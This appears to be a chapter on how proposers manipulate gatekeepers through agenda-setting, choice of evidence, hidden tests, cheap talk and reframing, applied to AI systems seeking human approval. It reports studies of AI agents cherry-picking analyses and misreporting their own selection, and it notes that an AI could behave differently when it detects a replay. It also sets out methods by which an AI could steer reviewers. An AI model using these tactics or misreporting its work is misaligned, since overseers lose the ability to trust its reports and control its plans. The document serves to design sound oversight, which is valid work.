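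Officials do not always use the power they have. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York State school districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the budget-maximisers of the setter model, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Romer and colleagues used district size as a rough indicator of officials' ambition and acknowledge that size may also reflect differences in what voters wanted. Still, the finding fits the table above, in which a proposer that wants what the gatekeeper wants asks for 4 however bad the status quo is.

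### One proposal after another

The setter model allows a single vote, but a proposer who can make several proposals in a row may do far better if the gatekeeper is a group.

Suppose a panel of three decides by majority vote, and each approved plan becomes the new status quo. Each member ranks four plans, the present one and Plans 1, 2 and 3. The proposer likes Plan 3 best, then Plan 2, then Plan 1, then the present plan.

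| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Present plan | Plan 3 | Plan 2 | Plan 1 |
| Ben | Plan 2 | Plan 1 | Present plan | Plan 3 |
| Carla | Plan 1 | Present plan | Plan 3 | Plan 2 |

Assume for now that the members are myopic, meaning they treat every vote as if it were the last. The proposer first offers Plan 1, which Ben and Carla prefer to the present plan. It then offers Plan 2, which Anna and Ben prefer to Plan 1, and finally Plan 3, which Anna and Carla prefer to Plan 2. Each proposal wins a majority, but all three members rank the final plan below the one they started with.

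This can happen because a different pair approves each step. Each member ranks the plans consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle: a majority prefers Plan 1 to the present plan, Plan 2 to Plan 1, Plan 3 to Plan 2, and the present plan to Plan 3.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles are normal when policies differ in more than one respect. Suppose that every policy is a point on a plane, with spending along one axis and strictness of regulation along the other, and that each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. For almost any arrangement of the voters' ideals, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) explains that in such settings, a proposer facing myopic voters can obtain any policy it wants by putting its proposals in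 the right order.

Nobody can do this to a single gatekeeper with consistent preferences. The gatekeeper approves a change only if it ranks the new option at least as high as the current one, so after any number of approvals, it ranks the final option at least as high as the original. The gatekeeper would therefore have accepted the final option in the first round. A proposer that can find that option gains nothing by reaching it in many steps, although the proposer may still leave the gatekeeper no better off, as in the setter model.

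Even a small tolerance for losses can make a gate inconsistent. A gate that accepts anything up to 1% worse than the current state would reject a 40% loss proposed all at once, but 50 approvals in a row could produce almost exactly that loss. Measuring each proposal against a fixed starting point would prevent this.

### Voters who look ahead

McKelvey's voters don't consider what the proposer will do next. Earlier research gave some support to the idea that a panel that did would be safe. In the example, if the proposer must fix its whole list of proposals in advance and the three members look ahead, the best it can get is Plan 2.

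Ali and colleagues dropped the fixed list and let the proposer choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. The proposer cannot commit to any future proposal, and the voters know this. Everyone knows how many rounds there will be. The plan in place after the final round takes effect.

The result comes from working backwards from the last round, when the proposer offers the plan it likes best among those that a majority prefers to the one then in place. It would offer Plan 1 if the present plan were still in place, Plan 2 if Plan 1 were, and Plan 3 if Plan 2 were. The members can work this out too, so in earlier rounds they vote according to where each choice will eventually lead.

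| Plan in force | Final plan, one round left | Final plan, two rounds left | Final plan, three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present plan | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
| Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 3 |
| Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 3 | Plan 3 |

Suppose the present plan is in force with two rounds left, and the proposer offers Plan 1. If the panel approves, Plan 1 is in force for the last round, which leads to Plan 2. If the panel rejects it, the present plan stays in force for the last round, which leads to Plan 1. Anna and Ben prefer Plan 2 to Plan 1, so they approve. With three rounds left, the proposer again offers Plan 1. Approval now leads to Plan 3 and rejection to Plan 2. Anna and Carla prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2, so they approve.

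The panel has reached Plan 3 again, with every member foreseeing where the votes would lead. Anna and Carla would both prefer to reject everything and keep the present plan, but Carla could not be trusted to keep to that agreement. In the last round, the proposer would offer Plan 1, which Carla prefers to the present plan, and Ben would vote for it too. Anna foresees this, so she accepts Plan 3, which she prefers to Plan 1. Ali and colleagues leave open whether voters could protect themselves by forming lasting blocs.

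Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every option other than the proposer's favourite, there is another option that both the proposer and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that, given enough rounds, the proposer gets its favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. When the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, one round fewer than the number of options is enough, so three rounds are enough for the panel's four plans.

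The condition almost always holds if policies differ in three or more respects and each voter prefers policies closest to an ideal. This is true even when the voters' ideals lie close together and the proposer's lies far away, so near-agreement among reviewers does not by itself make a panel safe. The proposer may then need many rounds, because each step can offer only a small gain, but an AI may be able to go through them with little effort.

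A proposer can get its way faster when it can shift money or other benefits from one voter to another, because in each round it can take away at least one voter's share with the support of the rest. Three rounds are then enough under any voting rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. So a proposer facing a decision with only one or two dimensions has a reason to bundle it with another issue, even one on which it already has what it wants.

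These results assume that the proposer knows every voter's preferences, which the Oregon officials did not. Ali and colleagues also cite findings that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence over policy. That fits the theory, though chairs have sources of influence besides the right to propose.

The condition fails in several cases that matter for designing a gate. When a decision has only one dimension, such as the size of a budget, and the current position lies between the median voter's ideal and the proposer's, no series of proposals can get a majority to move to a point the proposer likes better. The condition also fails for a single gatekeeper whose favourite differs from the proposer's, because no proposal can be better for that gatekeeper than its own favourite. A unanimity rule gives every panel member the same protection. In the example, Anna would veto every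 change and the present plan would survive. But a unanimous panel also rejects any improvement that one member dislikes.

A known deadline also helps the proposer. If proposals can continue indefinitely, the proposer in the example gets no further than Plan 1. The members know that if they approved Plan 2, the proposer would then offer Plan 3 and win. Ben and Carla prefer Plan 1 to Plan 3, so they reject Plan 2. If there is a final round, the proposer can offer Plan 2 then, and nobody has to fear a further change. Ali and colleagues conclude that a proposer does best with a moderate number of rounds and a fixed end, and that one who has no natural deadline has good reason to invent one.

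## The case that choosing the evidence steers even a rational judge

The voters in the setter model know how much they like each budget, but a gatekeeper judging a new drug or an AI's maintenance plan often doesn't know whether the proposal is good and relies on tests that the proposer chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out how much the proposer can gain from choosing the tests when the gatekeeper reasons perfectly, knows what the proposer wants and sees every result. Their main example is a criminal trial.

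### The prosecutor and the judge

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so he convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She decides which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call and what to ask them, but must by law report the full result.

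With no investigation the judge acquits everybody, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation is less accurate than that. It has two possible results, "guilty" and "innocent", with these probabilities:

P("guilty" | defendant is guilty) = 1

P("guilty" | defendant is innocent) = 3/7

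All 30 guilty defendants get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones (3/7). A judge who sees "guilty" knows that the defendant is one of these 60 people, half of whom are guilty, so the posterior is exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts. The other 40 defendants are all innocent, and the judge acquits them.

| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
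|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. No investigation can do better for the prosecutor, because the judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so the convicted group cannot contain more innocent people than guilty ones. The figure of 60 depends on the judge convicting when the odds are exactly even. If the judge acquitted in that case, the prosecutor could lower the 3/7 (about 42.9%) to 42% and still win 59.4% of cases.

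A prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts would choose the investigation that reveals the truth, and one who wanted acquittals would not investigate. With the same judge and the same defendants, the conviction rate can therefore range from 0 to 60%, depending on what the prosecutor wants. This is influence in the sense defined earlier, and it involves no false statement or error of reasoning.

Every acquittal is correct, but half of the convictions are wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this pattern is fairly general. When the gatekeeper takes the action the proposer likes least, that action is certain to be right, but when the gatekeeper does what the proposer wants, the evidence is only just strong enough to justify it. An owner who audited only the rejections would therefore find nothing wrong. A little extra evidence of the judge's own would improve the verdicts, because the judge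 is indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" result. However, a prosecutor who expected the judge to look further would design a different investigation.

The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right with the prosecutor's best investigation, the same number as with no investigation. Evidence can never make a rational judge do worse on average, because the judge can always ignore the result and will change a decision only if the new one is at least as good given that result. This guarantee holds only on average, so it doesn't protect the 30 innocent people who would have gone free without the investigation. It also compares the prosecutor's evidence only with no evidence, whereas an honest investigator would have made all 100 verdicts correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow add that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in practice, the targets are probably not fully rational.

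### From the trial to any decision

The method behind the 60% works for other decisions too. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's posteriors average to the prior, so the proposer can first choose the spread of posteriors that serves it best and then work out a test that produces it.

Let μ be the judge's posterior probability of guilt, and let *w*(μ) be the proposer's payoff once the judge has acted on that posterior. In the trial, *w* is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so its graph is a single step. If a test leads to one of two posteriors, its value to the proposer is the average of *w* at those posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs. On the graph, this average is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points.

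The best test is the one that gives the greatest height. Repeating the exercise for every possible prior produces a new curve, *W*, called the *concave closure* of *w*. It is the lowest curve that never falls below *w* and has no dips in it. One way to picture it is to stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph. In the trial, the string runs straight up from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, and is flat from there on:

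*W*(μ) = 2μ if μ is at most 0.5, and *W*(μ) = 1 if μ is higher.

At the prior of 0.3, *w* is 0 and *W* is 0.6. The difference, 0.6, is the prosecutor's gain from choosing the evidence.

The string also shows which test to use. Above the prior of 0.3, it hangs between the points at μ = 0 and μ = 0.5, so the best test leads to those two posteriors. They average to 0.3 only if the higher one occurs 60% of the time, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an innocent defendant gets the result "guilty":

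(0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7.

The same steps apply to the earlier winter maintenance plan, which had a 60% chance of being sound and needed 75% for approval. The stress test in that example won approval for 66 plans in 100. For this judge, the string reaches its full height at 0.75, so its height at the prior is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. A proposer who wanted approval above all would pick a test that every sound plan and half of the flawed ones pass, and would win approval for 80 plans in 100. The formula, prior divided by threshold, also shows why a gatekeeper might gain by committing to a stricter threshold.

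### When choosing the evidence gains nothing

The proposer gains only where the string lies above the graph. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without an investigation, and evidence could not help the prosecutor. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a proposer gains nothing if there is no information it would want the gatekeeper to have.

The proposer also gains nothing if the graph has no dips. Suppose the judge set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, instead of convicting or acquitting, and the prosecutor wanted to raise as much in fines as possible. The graph would then be a straight line. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the average fine would be the same whatever test the prosecutor chose. The prosecutor's advantage in the original trial comes from the jump at 0.5, where a small change in belief reverses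 the verdict.

A gate that can only approve or reject has a jump of this kind. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the gatekeeper has a limited number of options and the proposer has something it would like the gatekeeper to know, the proposer gains from choosing the evidence at almost every prior. The gain may become very small as the number of options grows.

Some biased proposers would do best to reveal everything. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician wants to match a policy to the facts, while a lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the policy that fits the facts and a fixed, extreme target. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals the whole truth if the facts have more than half of the weight, and with no study if they have less than half. It doesn't matter how extreme the target is, because evidence cannot change the average policy. So a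 proposer can disagree strongly with the gatekeeper and still be a good source of evidence, if what it wants depends enough on the facts.

### Whether an AI would meet the assumptions

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the proposer can run any experiment and reports the result honestly, and that the judge knows how the experiment worked. An AI would meet some of these assumptions better than others.

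The model assumes that the proposer can run any experiment. No real proposer can, but the assumption is weaker than it looks, because the "truth" in the model can stand for whatever the best available test would show. The proposer then chooses only how much of that result to blur. How many tests an AI can find or invent depends on its capability, but AI agents can already produce a wide choice of evidence cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of a belief to hold, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and then chose one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

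Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing conclusions from the same data, even after the researchers had scrambled a dataset on immigration and support for the welfare state to remove any real link between the two. Yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most of the human experts who read a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. Each reported analysis could be respectable, but the reader had no idea how the agent had chosen it.

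The judge's protection depends on knowing the design. Suppose the prosecutor secretly repeats the investigation once whenever the result is "innocent", and the second result is independent of the first. An innocent defendant is then acquitted only if both results are "innocent", which has probability 4/7 × 4/7, or about 33%. A judge who believes there was only one investigation will convict 77 people in 100 and reach only 53 correct verdicts, well below the 70 the judge would have reached with no evidence.

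Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found that AI agents select their evidence in much this way. The researchers gave four leading agents simulated data that contained no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A standard significance test should give a false positive about 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. Readers could not rely on the agents' own accounts, because some agents selected strongly while claiming not to. In a separate test on real data about immigration, one model openly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose the same analysis again when it looked significant.

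An AI has one advantage over a human researcher in that its owner can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues replay an agent on many subsamples of the data. They measure how much more often it picks its original analysis on the subsamples where that analysis looks favourable, and use the ratio to correct the reported result. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. In effect, the method recovers the design that the judge needs to know. It works only if the agent selects analyses in a stable way, so an agent that could recognise a replay and behave differently might defeat it.

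A judge who knows that the proposer may be hiding results is much safer than one who doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a proposer facing a rational judge can gain no more from any other way of communicating than from openly choosing an experiment and honestly reporting the result. But it may gain just as much by hiding results. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a proposer that chooses its tests in private and shows only the results it likes, though it cannot fake them. The judge does not know how many tests the proposer could run.

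In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer wants to be at least 75% sure that it is good. Half of all sellers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. A good product always passes the test, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. Every seller runs as many tests as it can and shows the buyer only one pass, if it has any. About a third of the bad products get a pass this way, so of 100 products, 50 good ones and about 17 bad ones reach the buyer with a pass.

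If the seller had run a single test openly, a product that passed would have been 83% likely to be good. The buyer allows for the hidden tests and puts the figure at 75%, which is just high enough to buy. The seller makes up for the buyer's suspicion by using a stricter test, so two-thirds of the products sell, exactly as many as if the seller had chosen the best possible test in public and reported every result.

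Secrecy does hurt the proposer in other cases. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a proposer that runs one public test and can then run more in private. If the gatekeeper grants partial approval when the evidence is middling, the proposer would like to test again and reveal the result only if it earns full approval. A gatekeeper who is unsure enough about how many tests the proposer can run will suspect this, and the proposer can then no longer get the full benefit of choosing the evidence.

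The prosecutor does not have this problem, because the judge already convicts after the result "guilty", and no further evidence could change the verdict after "innocent". Dai and colleagues therefore find that the 60% conviction rate can survive as an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the prosecutor could have run any number of tests, there is also an equilibrium in which the judge assumes the worst about anything left unproved, and the prosecutor does no better than by revealing the truth.

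Faked results are more damaging, to the proposer as well as the gatekeeper. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) analyses a proposer that commissions a study and, with some probability, can influence the report. Raising that probability can benefit the gatekeeper, and it can make the proposer's payoff fall suddenly. In the trial, for example, if the judge knows that the prosecutor can rewrite the report 40% of the time, rewriting produces 28 false reports of guilt for every 100 defendants. The prosecutor can still reach 60 convictions by making the study itself more accurate. At 45%, rewriting would produce between 31 and 32 false reports, which is more than the number of guilty defendants. The judge then convicts nobody, however good the study is.

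Checking how often each message is sent can make some proposers' reports credible, even when they could tamper with individual results. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers tampering that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged. A prosecutor who cares only about the number of convictions gains nothing by swapping results between defendants, since the total stays at 60. If an AI wanted only as many approvals as possible, a gatekeeper who could check those frequencies would not need to verify each report.

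### Choosing the proposal as well as the evidence

An AI proposer would often both write the proposal and choose the tests. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models this case by giving Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter control of the evidence. The status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal policy is 1. Neither side knows the gatekeeper's ideal, because it depends on facts that only a study could reveal. The proposer can commission any study it likes. The gatekeeper's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal, so it accepts any proposal up to twice its expected ideal. The voter in the earlier example, whose ideal was 4, followed the same rule by accepting anything up to 8.

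Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with an industry lobbyist who always wants less regulation and a legislator whose view depends on how much environmental damage deregulation would do. Suppose the legislator's ideal cut in regulation is equally likely to be any value from −1 to 1, where a negative value means the legislator would want tighter rules.

| Study | What the legislator approves | Average cut |
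|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0 |
| Reveals the ideal cut exactly | twice the ideal if it is positive, up to 1 | 0.375 |
| Reveals only whether the ideal is above −1/3 | a cut of 2/3, two times in three | 0.444 |

Without a study, the legislator's expected ideal is 0, so the legislator approves no cut. The last study in the table is the best one for a lobbyist whose loss is also the square of the distance from its own ideal. If the study shows that the legislator's ideal lies above −1/3, that ideal is equally likely to be anywhere between −1/3 and 1. The average is then 1/3, and the legislator accepts a cut of 2/3.

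The legislator is right to accept on this evidence, but would reject half of these cuts if the study revealed everything, because an ideal below 1/3 is closer to the status quo than to a cut of 2/3. On average the legislator is exactly as well off as if the status quo had stayed in place every time, so the lobbyist gets all the benefit of the study.

Kim and colleagues assume that the proposer is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a guaranteed policy to a gamble with the same average. They prove that its best choice is then always either no information or a test with two results. If the gatekeeper's ideal is never below the status quo, no information is best. In that case, the policy that the gatekeeper will accept is proportional to its expected ideal, and evidence cannot raise that expectation on average but can only make the outcome less predictable.

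Evidence strictly helps the proposer when the gatekeeper's ideal might lie far enough on the other side of the status quo, which in the example means that the range of possible ideals extends below −1/3. Bad news then does the lobbyist little harm, because a legislator who learns that the rules should be tighter can only reject the cut, not propose tighter ones. Good news lets the lobbyist ask for more. The right to propose therefore makes control of the evidence more valuable, especially when the two sides are likely to disagree.

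The two-result test can be as simple as asking a well-chosen expert for an endorsement. Kim and colleagues suggest that a lobbyist facing a friendly legislature would go to a free-market think tank, which would object to deregulation only if the consequences were catastrophic. If the legislature were more sceptical, the lobbyist would choose a more centrist think tank. An AI that could choose its own reviewer could do something similar.

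These findings depend on the squared loss. If the gatekeeper's loss were proportional to the distance instead, the best study could need more than two possible results, and the proposer could gain by seeing the result before writing the proposal. The proposer must also be bound to report the result truthfully. The proposer wants the same thing whatever the facts are, so the gatekeeper would learn nothing from its unsupported word.

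### An AI that knows the answers

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, apply the theory to a misaligned AI. In their model, the world consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, written as ones and zeros, such as whether each part of a machine is safe, with 1 for "safe". The AI sees all the facts. The human knows only how likely each combination is, and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each fact the human guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct.

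The AI commits itself to a rule for what to reveal in each case. The human knows the rule, sees the message and makes the best guesses. Let *R*₀ be the score that the human would expect with no message, and *R* the expected score when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

*R* ≤ (*n* + *R*₀) / 2.

The right-hand side is halfway between the human's score without help and a perfect score. If there are ten facts and the human would get six right without help, the misaligned AI's messages can raise that to at most eight. Guessing without help gets at least half the facts right on average, so the AI can multiply the human's score by at most 3/2.

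The proof starts from a trade-off between the two scores. On any one fact, the human and the AI can both score a point only if the true answer is 1. Otherwise, at most one of them can. This caps the sum of their expected scores, so guaranteeing the AI a minimum limits how well the human can do.

Yachbes and Tardos find such a minimum by having the AI draw a second, imaginary set of answers from the same probabilities as the real one. The AI then tells the human that one of the two sets is the truth, without saying which. Wherever either set has a 1, the human thinks a 1 is at least 50% likely and can reasonably guess it. The AI's best rule must score at least as well as this one, which gives the minimum.

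The human gains nothing if the facts are independent of one another, because the AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treats a defendant, and the human's score stays at *R*₀. With a single fact that has a 30% chance of being 1, the model is the same as the prosecutor's trial, and the human is right 70% of the time with or without the AI. The human can gain when the facts are related, because a message that pushes one guess towards 1 may reveal something about another fact. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-fact case in which the expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of about 1.26. The largest possible factor is between that and 1.5.

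The 3/2 is an upper limit on how much a misaligned AI can help, and such an AI may not help at all. The figure of 3.9 is also a best case, because where several rules suit the AI equally well, Yachbes and Tardos count the one that is best for the human. The bound is more informative as a measure of how much help is lost because of the AI's aims. An AI that wanted the human to be right would reveal every answer and produce a perfect score. A misaligned AI with the same knowledge therefore withholds at least half of the improvement an aligned one would provide.

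The calculation also assumes that the human knows the AI's rule and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so it gives no lower bound for people who trust the AI too much. Yachbes and Tardos leave open what happens when the AI sees only part of the truth, when some combinations of correct answers matter more than others, and when several AIs with different aims compete to inform the same person.

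## How far explanations and framings can move a gatekeeper

An AI's proposal will usually come with an explanation, and often nobody can check all of it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) began the theory of what such unchecked talk can achieve. It analyzes how much an informed adviser can tell a decision-maker when the two want somewhat different things and sending a message brings no direct reward or penalty.

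### An adviser with a known bias

In the textbook version, a fact *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. The listener chooses a number *y* and loses (*y* − *t*)², so it wants *y* to equal *t*. The adviser loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so it wants *y* to be higher than *t* by *b*, its bias. The listener knows *b*. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an economic adviser who knows how close the economy is to a recession and always favours a slightly deeper cut in interest rates than the decision-maker does.

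Complete honesty cannot last here. If the listener took every report at face value, the adviser would report *t* + *b* and get exactly what it wanted, and the listener would then have reason to stop believing the reports. Vaguer reports can survive, though. Suppose the adviser says only which of several ranges *t* falls in, and the listener picks the midpoint of that range. When *t* is exactly at the cut-off between two ranges, the adviser must like both midpoints equally, or it would misreport facts close to the cut-off. If the lower range has length *L*, the upper has length *U* and the cut-off is *a*, the midpoints are *a* − *L*/2 and *a* + *U*/2. The adviser's ideal, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

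*a* + *b* = *a* + (*U* − *L*)/4, so *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer with a bias of 0.05. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 if the shortest has length *d* ≈ 0.133, the solution to *d* + (*d* + 0.2) + (*d* + 0.4) = 1. A fourth range would not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

| Message | Range of *t* | Listener's choice |
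|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The message that suits the adviser best is also the vaguest. As the bias grows, the lower ranges shrink and disappear. When there are two ranges, the shorter has length (1 − 4*b*)/2, which reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. At or above that bias, the adviser can convey nothing, and the listener chooses 0.5 whatever it hears. Economists call this "babbling", and it can also happen when the bias is small, because an adviser whose listener ignores it has no reason to say anything useful.

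In this model, the listener loses information but is not misled on average. When the adviser says "high", the true value averages 0.733, which is exactly what the listener assumes. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) shows that the rule that posteriors average to the prior holds for talk too. With a bias of 0.05, the listener's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is about 0.018 but would be only 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth.

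### Asking for approval

That adviser wants a higher number only up to a point. A proposer that wants approval whatever the facts are is in a weaker position. Suppose the judge gives the winter maintenance plan a 60% chance of being sound and needs 75% to approve it. The proposer will always choose a speech with the best chance of approval, whether its plan is sound or flawed, so every speech it uses must win approval equally often. If that rate were above zero, the judge would have to be at least 75% sure the plan was sound after every speech. This is impossible because the judge's beliefs across the speeches must average 60%, so the judge never approves the plan.

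The proposer's arguments might still move the judge's belief to 50% or 70%, but they cannot change the decision, because the judge knows the proposer would argue just as well for a flawed plan. If the proposer could instead choose the stress test and had to report the result, it would get 80 out of 100 such plans approved.

Such a speaker also gains nothing from talk when the listener's response is a matter of degree, as Little proves. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about an official who always wants a politician to do as much as possible, if the two interact only once.

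The argument holds only if nobody can check what the proposer says. An explanation is evidence if it points to a log file the judge can open or sets out a proof the judge can follow. The argument also fails if the proposer cares somewhat whether the plan is sound, because its words may then be informative, as the biased adviser's are.

### Several proposals at once

Talk becomes more useful when the gatekeeper has several proposals to choose from. Suppose there are two maintenance plans, each with an independent 60% chance of being sound. The proposer knows which are sound and wants the gatekeeper to approve one, but doesn't care which. It can honestly recommend a sound plan whenever there is one. Both plans are flawed only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the recommended plan is 84% likely to be sound, and the gatekeeper approves it. With three plans, the figure is about 94%. The proposer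 has no reason to lie, because the gatekeeper would approve whichever plan it recommended.

A judge who would reject each plan alone therefore approves one on the proposer's word, and is right to do so. Being able to produce more proposals makes the proposer's talk more effective here, but only if the judge sees the alternatives. If the proposer submitted one plan and said it was the best of ten, that would be another claim nobody could check.

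Talk can help even when the proposer has a favourite. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, with equal odds for each, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% confident that it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first does and 0 if neither does, regardless of which is good. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend the second reform.

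In 30 of 60 such decisions, the second reform is the good one. The think tank recommends the second reform in all 30 and in 10 of the others. That recommendation is right 30 times in 40, or exactly 75%, so the lawmaker is indifferent and passes the reform half the time. The think tank recommends the first reform in the remaining 20 cases, where it is always right and the lawmaker always follows its advice. Each recommendation is worth an average of 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. The lawmaker passes 40 reforms, 35 of them good, and would have passed none without advice.

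Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that a sender of this kind "gains credibility by degrading self-serving information". The think tank's recommendations of its favourite option have to be unreliable enough that the lawmaker often ignores them.

In their general result, a proposer that can only talk must keep the stretched string level, because every message it uses must be worth the same to it. If it controlled the evidence, it could run the string between any two points on the graph of its payoff. For a single maintenance plan, the graph stays at zero for every belief below 75%, so no level string above zero spans the prior of 60%. For the think tank, a level string at height 1 spans the prior. If the think tank could bind itself to a reporting rule, it could use a sloping string and get an average payoff of 1.67.

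All of this requires the listener to know what the speaker wants. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) shows that an expert with known motives can make credible and quite detailed comparisons between aspects of a decision. But *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a later result by Diehl and Kuzmics that a certain kind of uncertainty about the expert's preferences makes informative communication impossible in that kind of model. A proposer with even a slight hidden preference for one plan would want to recommend it every time, and an AI's owner will seldom know its aims precisely enough to rule out such a preference.

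### Recommending what will be accepted

The think tank and the lawmaker can disagree about which reform to pass. In *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), Che, Dessein and Kartik show that advice can go wrong even when the adviser and the gatekeeper rank the proposals identically. Their adviser differs from the gatekeeper only in placing no value on the status quo. This example uses invented numbers and three equally likely cases.

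| Case | Value of Plan A | Value of Plan B | Value of the status quo to the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |

Only the adviser knows which case is true. An honest adviser would recommend Plan A in Case 1 and Plan B in the other two. But Plan B is worth only 6 on average when an honest adviser recommends it, so the gatekeeper would reject it and keep the status quo. The adviser gets nothing from the status quo and prefers Plan A to a rejection, so it recommends Plan A in all three cases. The gatekeeper approves because Plan A is worth 7 on average.

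Both sides lose in Case 2 because the adviser can't successfully recommend Plan B, which is worth 8, more than Plan A or the status quo. The adviser favours the plan that looks better to a gatekeeper who assumes honest advice, and the gatekeeper ends up with 7 on average.

If the status quo were worth only 5.5, the gatekeeper would accept an honest recommendation of Plan B. The adviser would then have no reason to hide its opinion, and the gatekeeper would average 8.3. So a better status quo can make advice worse, although it protects voters from an ambitious agenda setter. An AI that gained from approvals and lost nothing when a good status quo was replaced would have the same incentive to pander.

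### Choosing how the facts are read

The models so far assume that the listener already knows how each piece of evidence bears on the decision. In practice, people often need someone to explain what the evidence means. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the listener has some data and an initial way of interpreting it. The persuader cannot alter the data but can suggest another interpretation. The listener adopts whichever interpretation makes the known data more probable, then uses it to apply Bayes' rule.

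Suppose that the maintenance plan, again with a 60% prior, has gone through six trial runs. The first three failed and the last three succeeded. The judge initially assumes that a sound plan succeeds in 80% of runs and a flawed one in 40%. The probability of this exact sequence is

0.2³ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.004 for a sound plan, and 0.6³ × 0.4³ ≈ 0.014 for a flawed one.

Weighting these by the prior gives the data an overall probability of 0.8%. The judge's belief that the plan is sound falls to 31%.

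The proposer then explains that a faulty sensor spoiled the first three runs and that engineers have since replaced it. If so, any plan would have failed those runs, and only the three successes are informative. The probability of three successes is 0.8³ = 0.512 for a sound plan and 0.4³ = 0.064 for a flawed one, or 0.33 overall. The data are about 42 times as probable under the new interpretation as under the old one. The judge adopts the new interpretation, becomes 92% confident in the plan and approves it.

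The sensor story may be true, but it fits well partly because the proposer invented or selected it after seeing the results. The listener in this model makes no allowance for that. A fully rational judge would also consider how plausible the story was before the trials. If the judge had given the story a 1% chance, belief in the plan would rise only to 49%, and the judge would still reject the plan. The listener's weakness matters more when the proposer is more capable, because the proposer can search through more stories to find one that fits.

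Reinterpretation has limits. If the judge's own interpretation had given the data a probability of 90%, a rival interpretation would have to give them at least that probability. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief in the plan could then rise from 60% to at most 0.6/0.9, or 67%, which would be too low for approval. Persuaders have the most freedom when the data are surprising and the listener has no good explanation for them.

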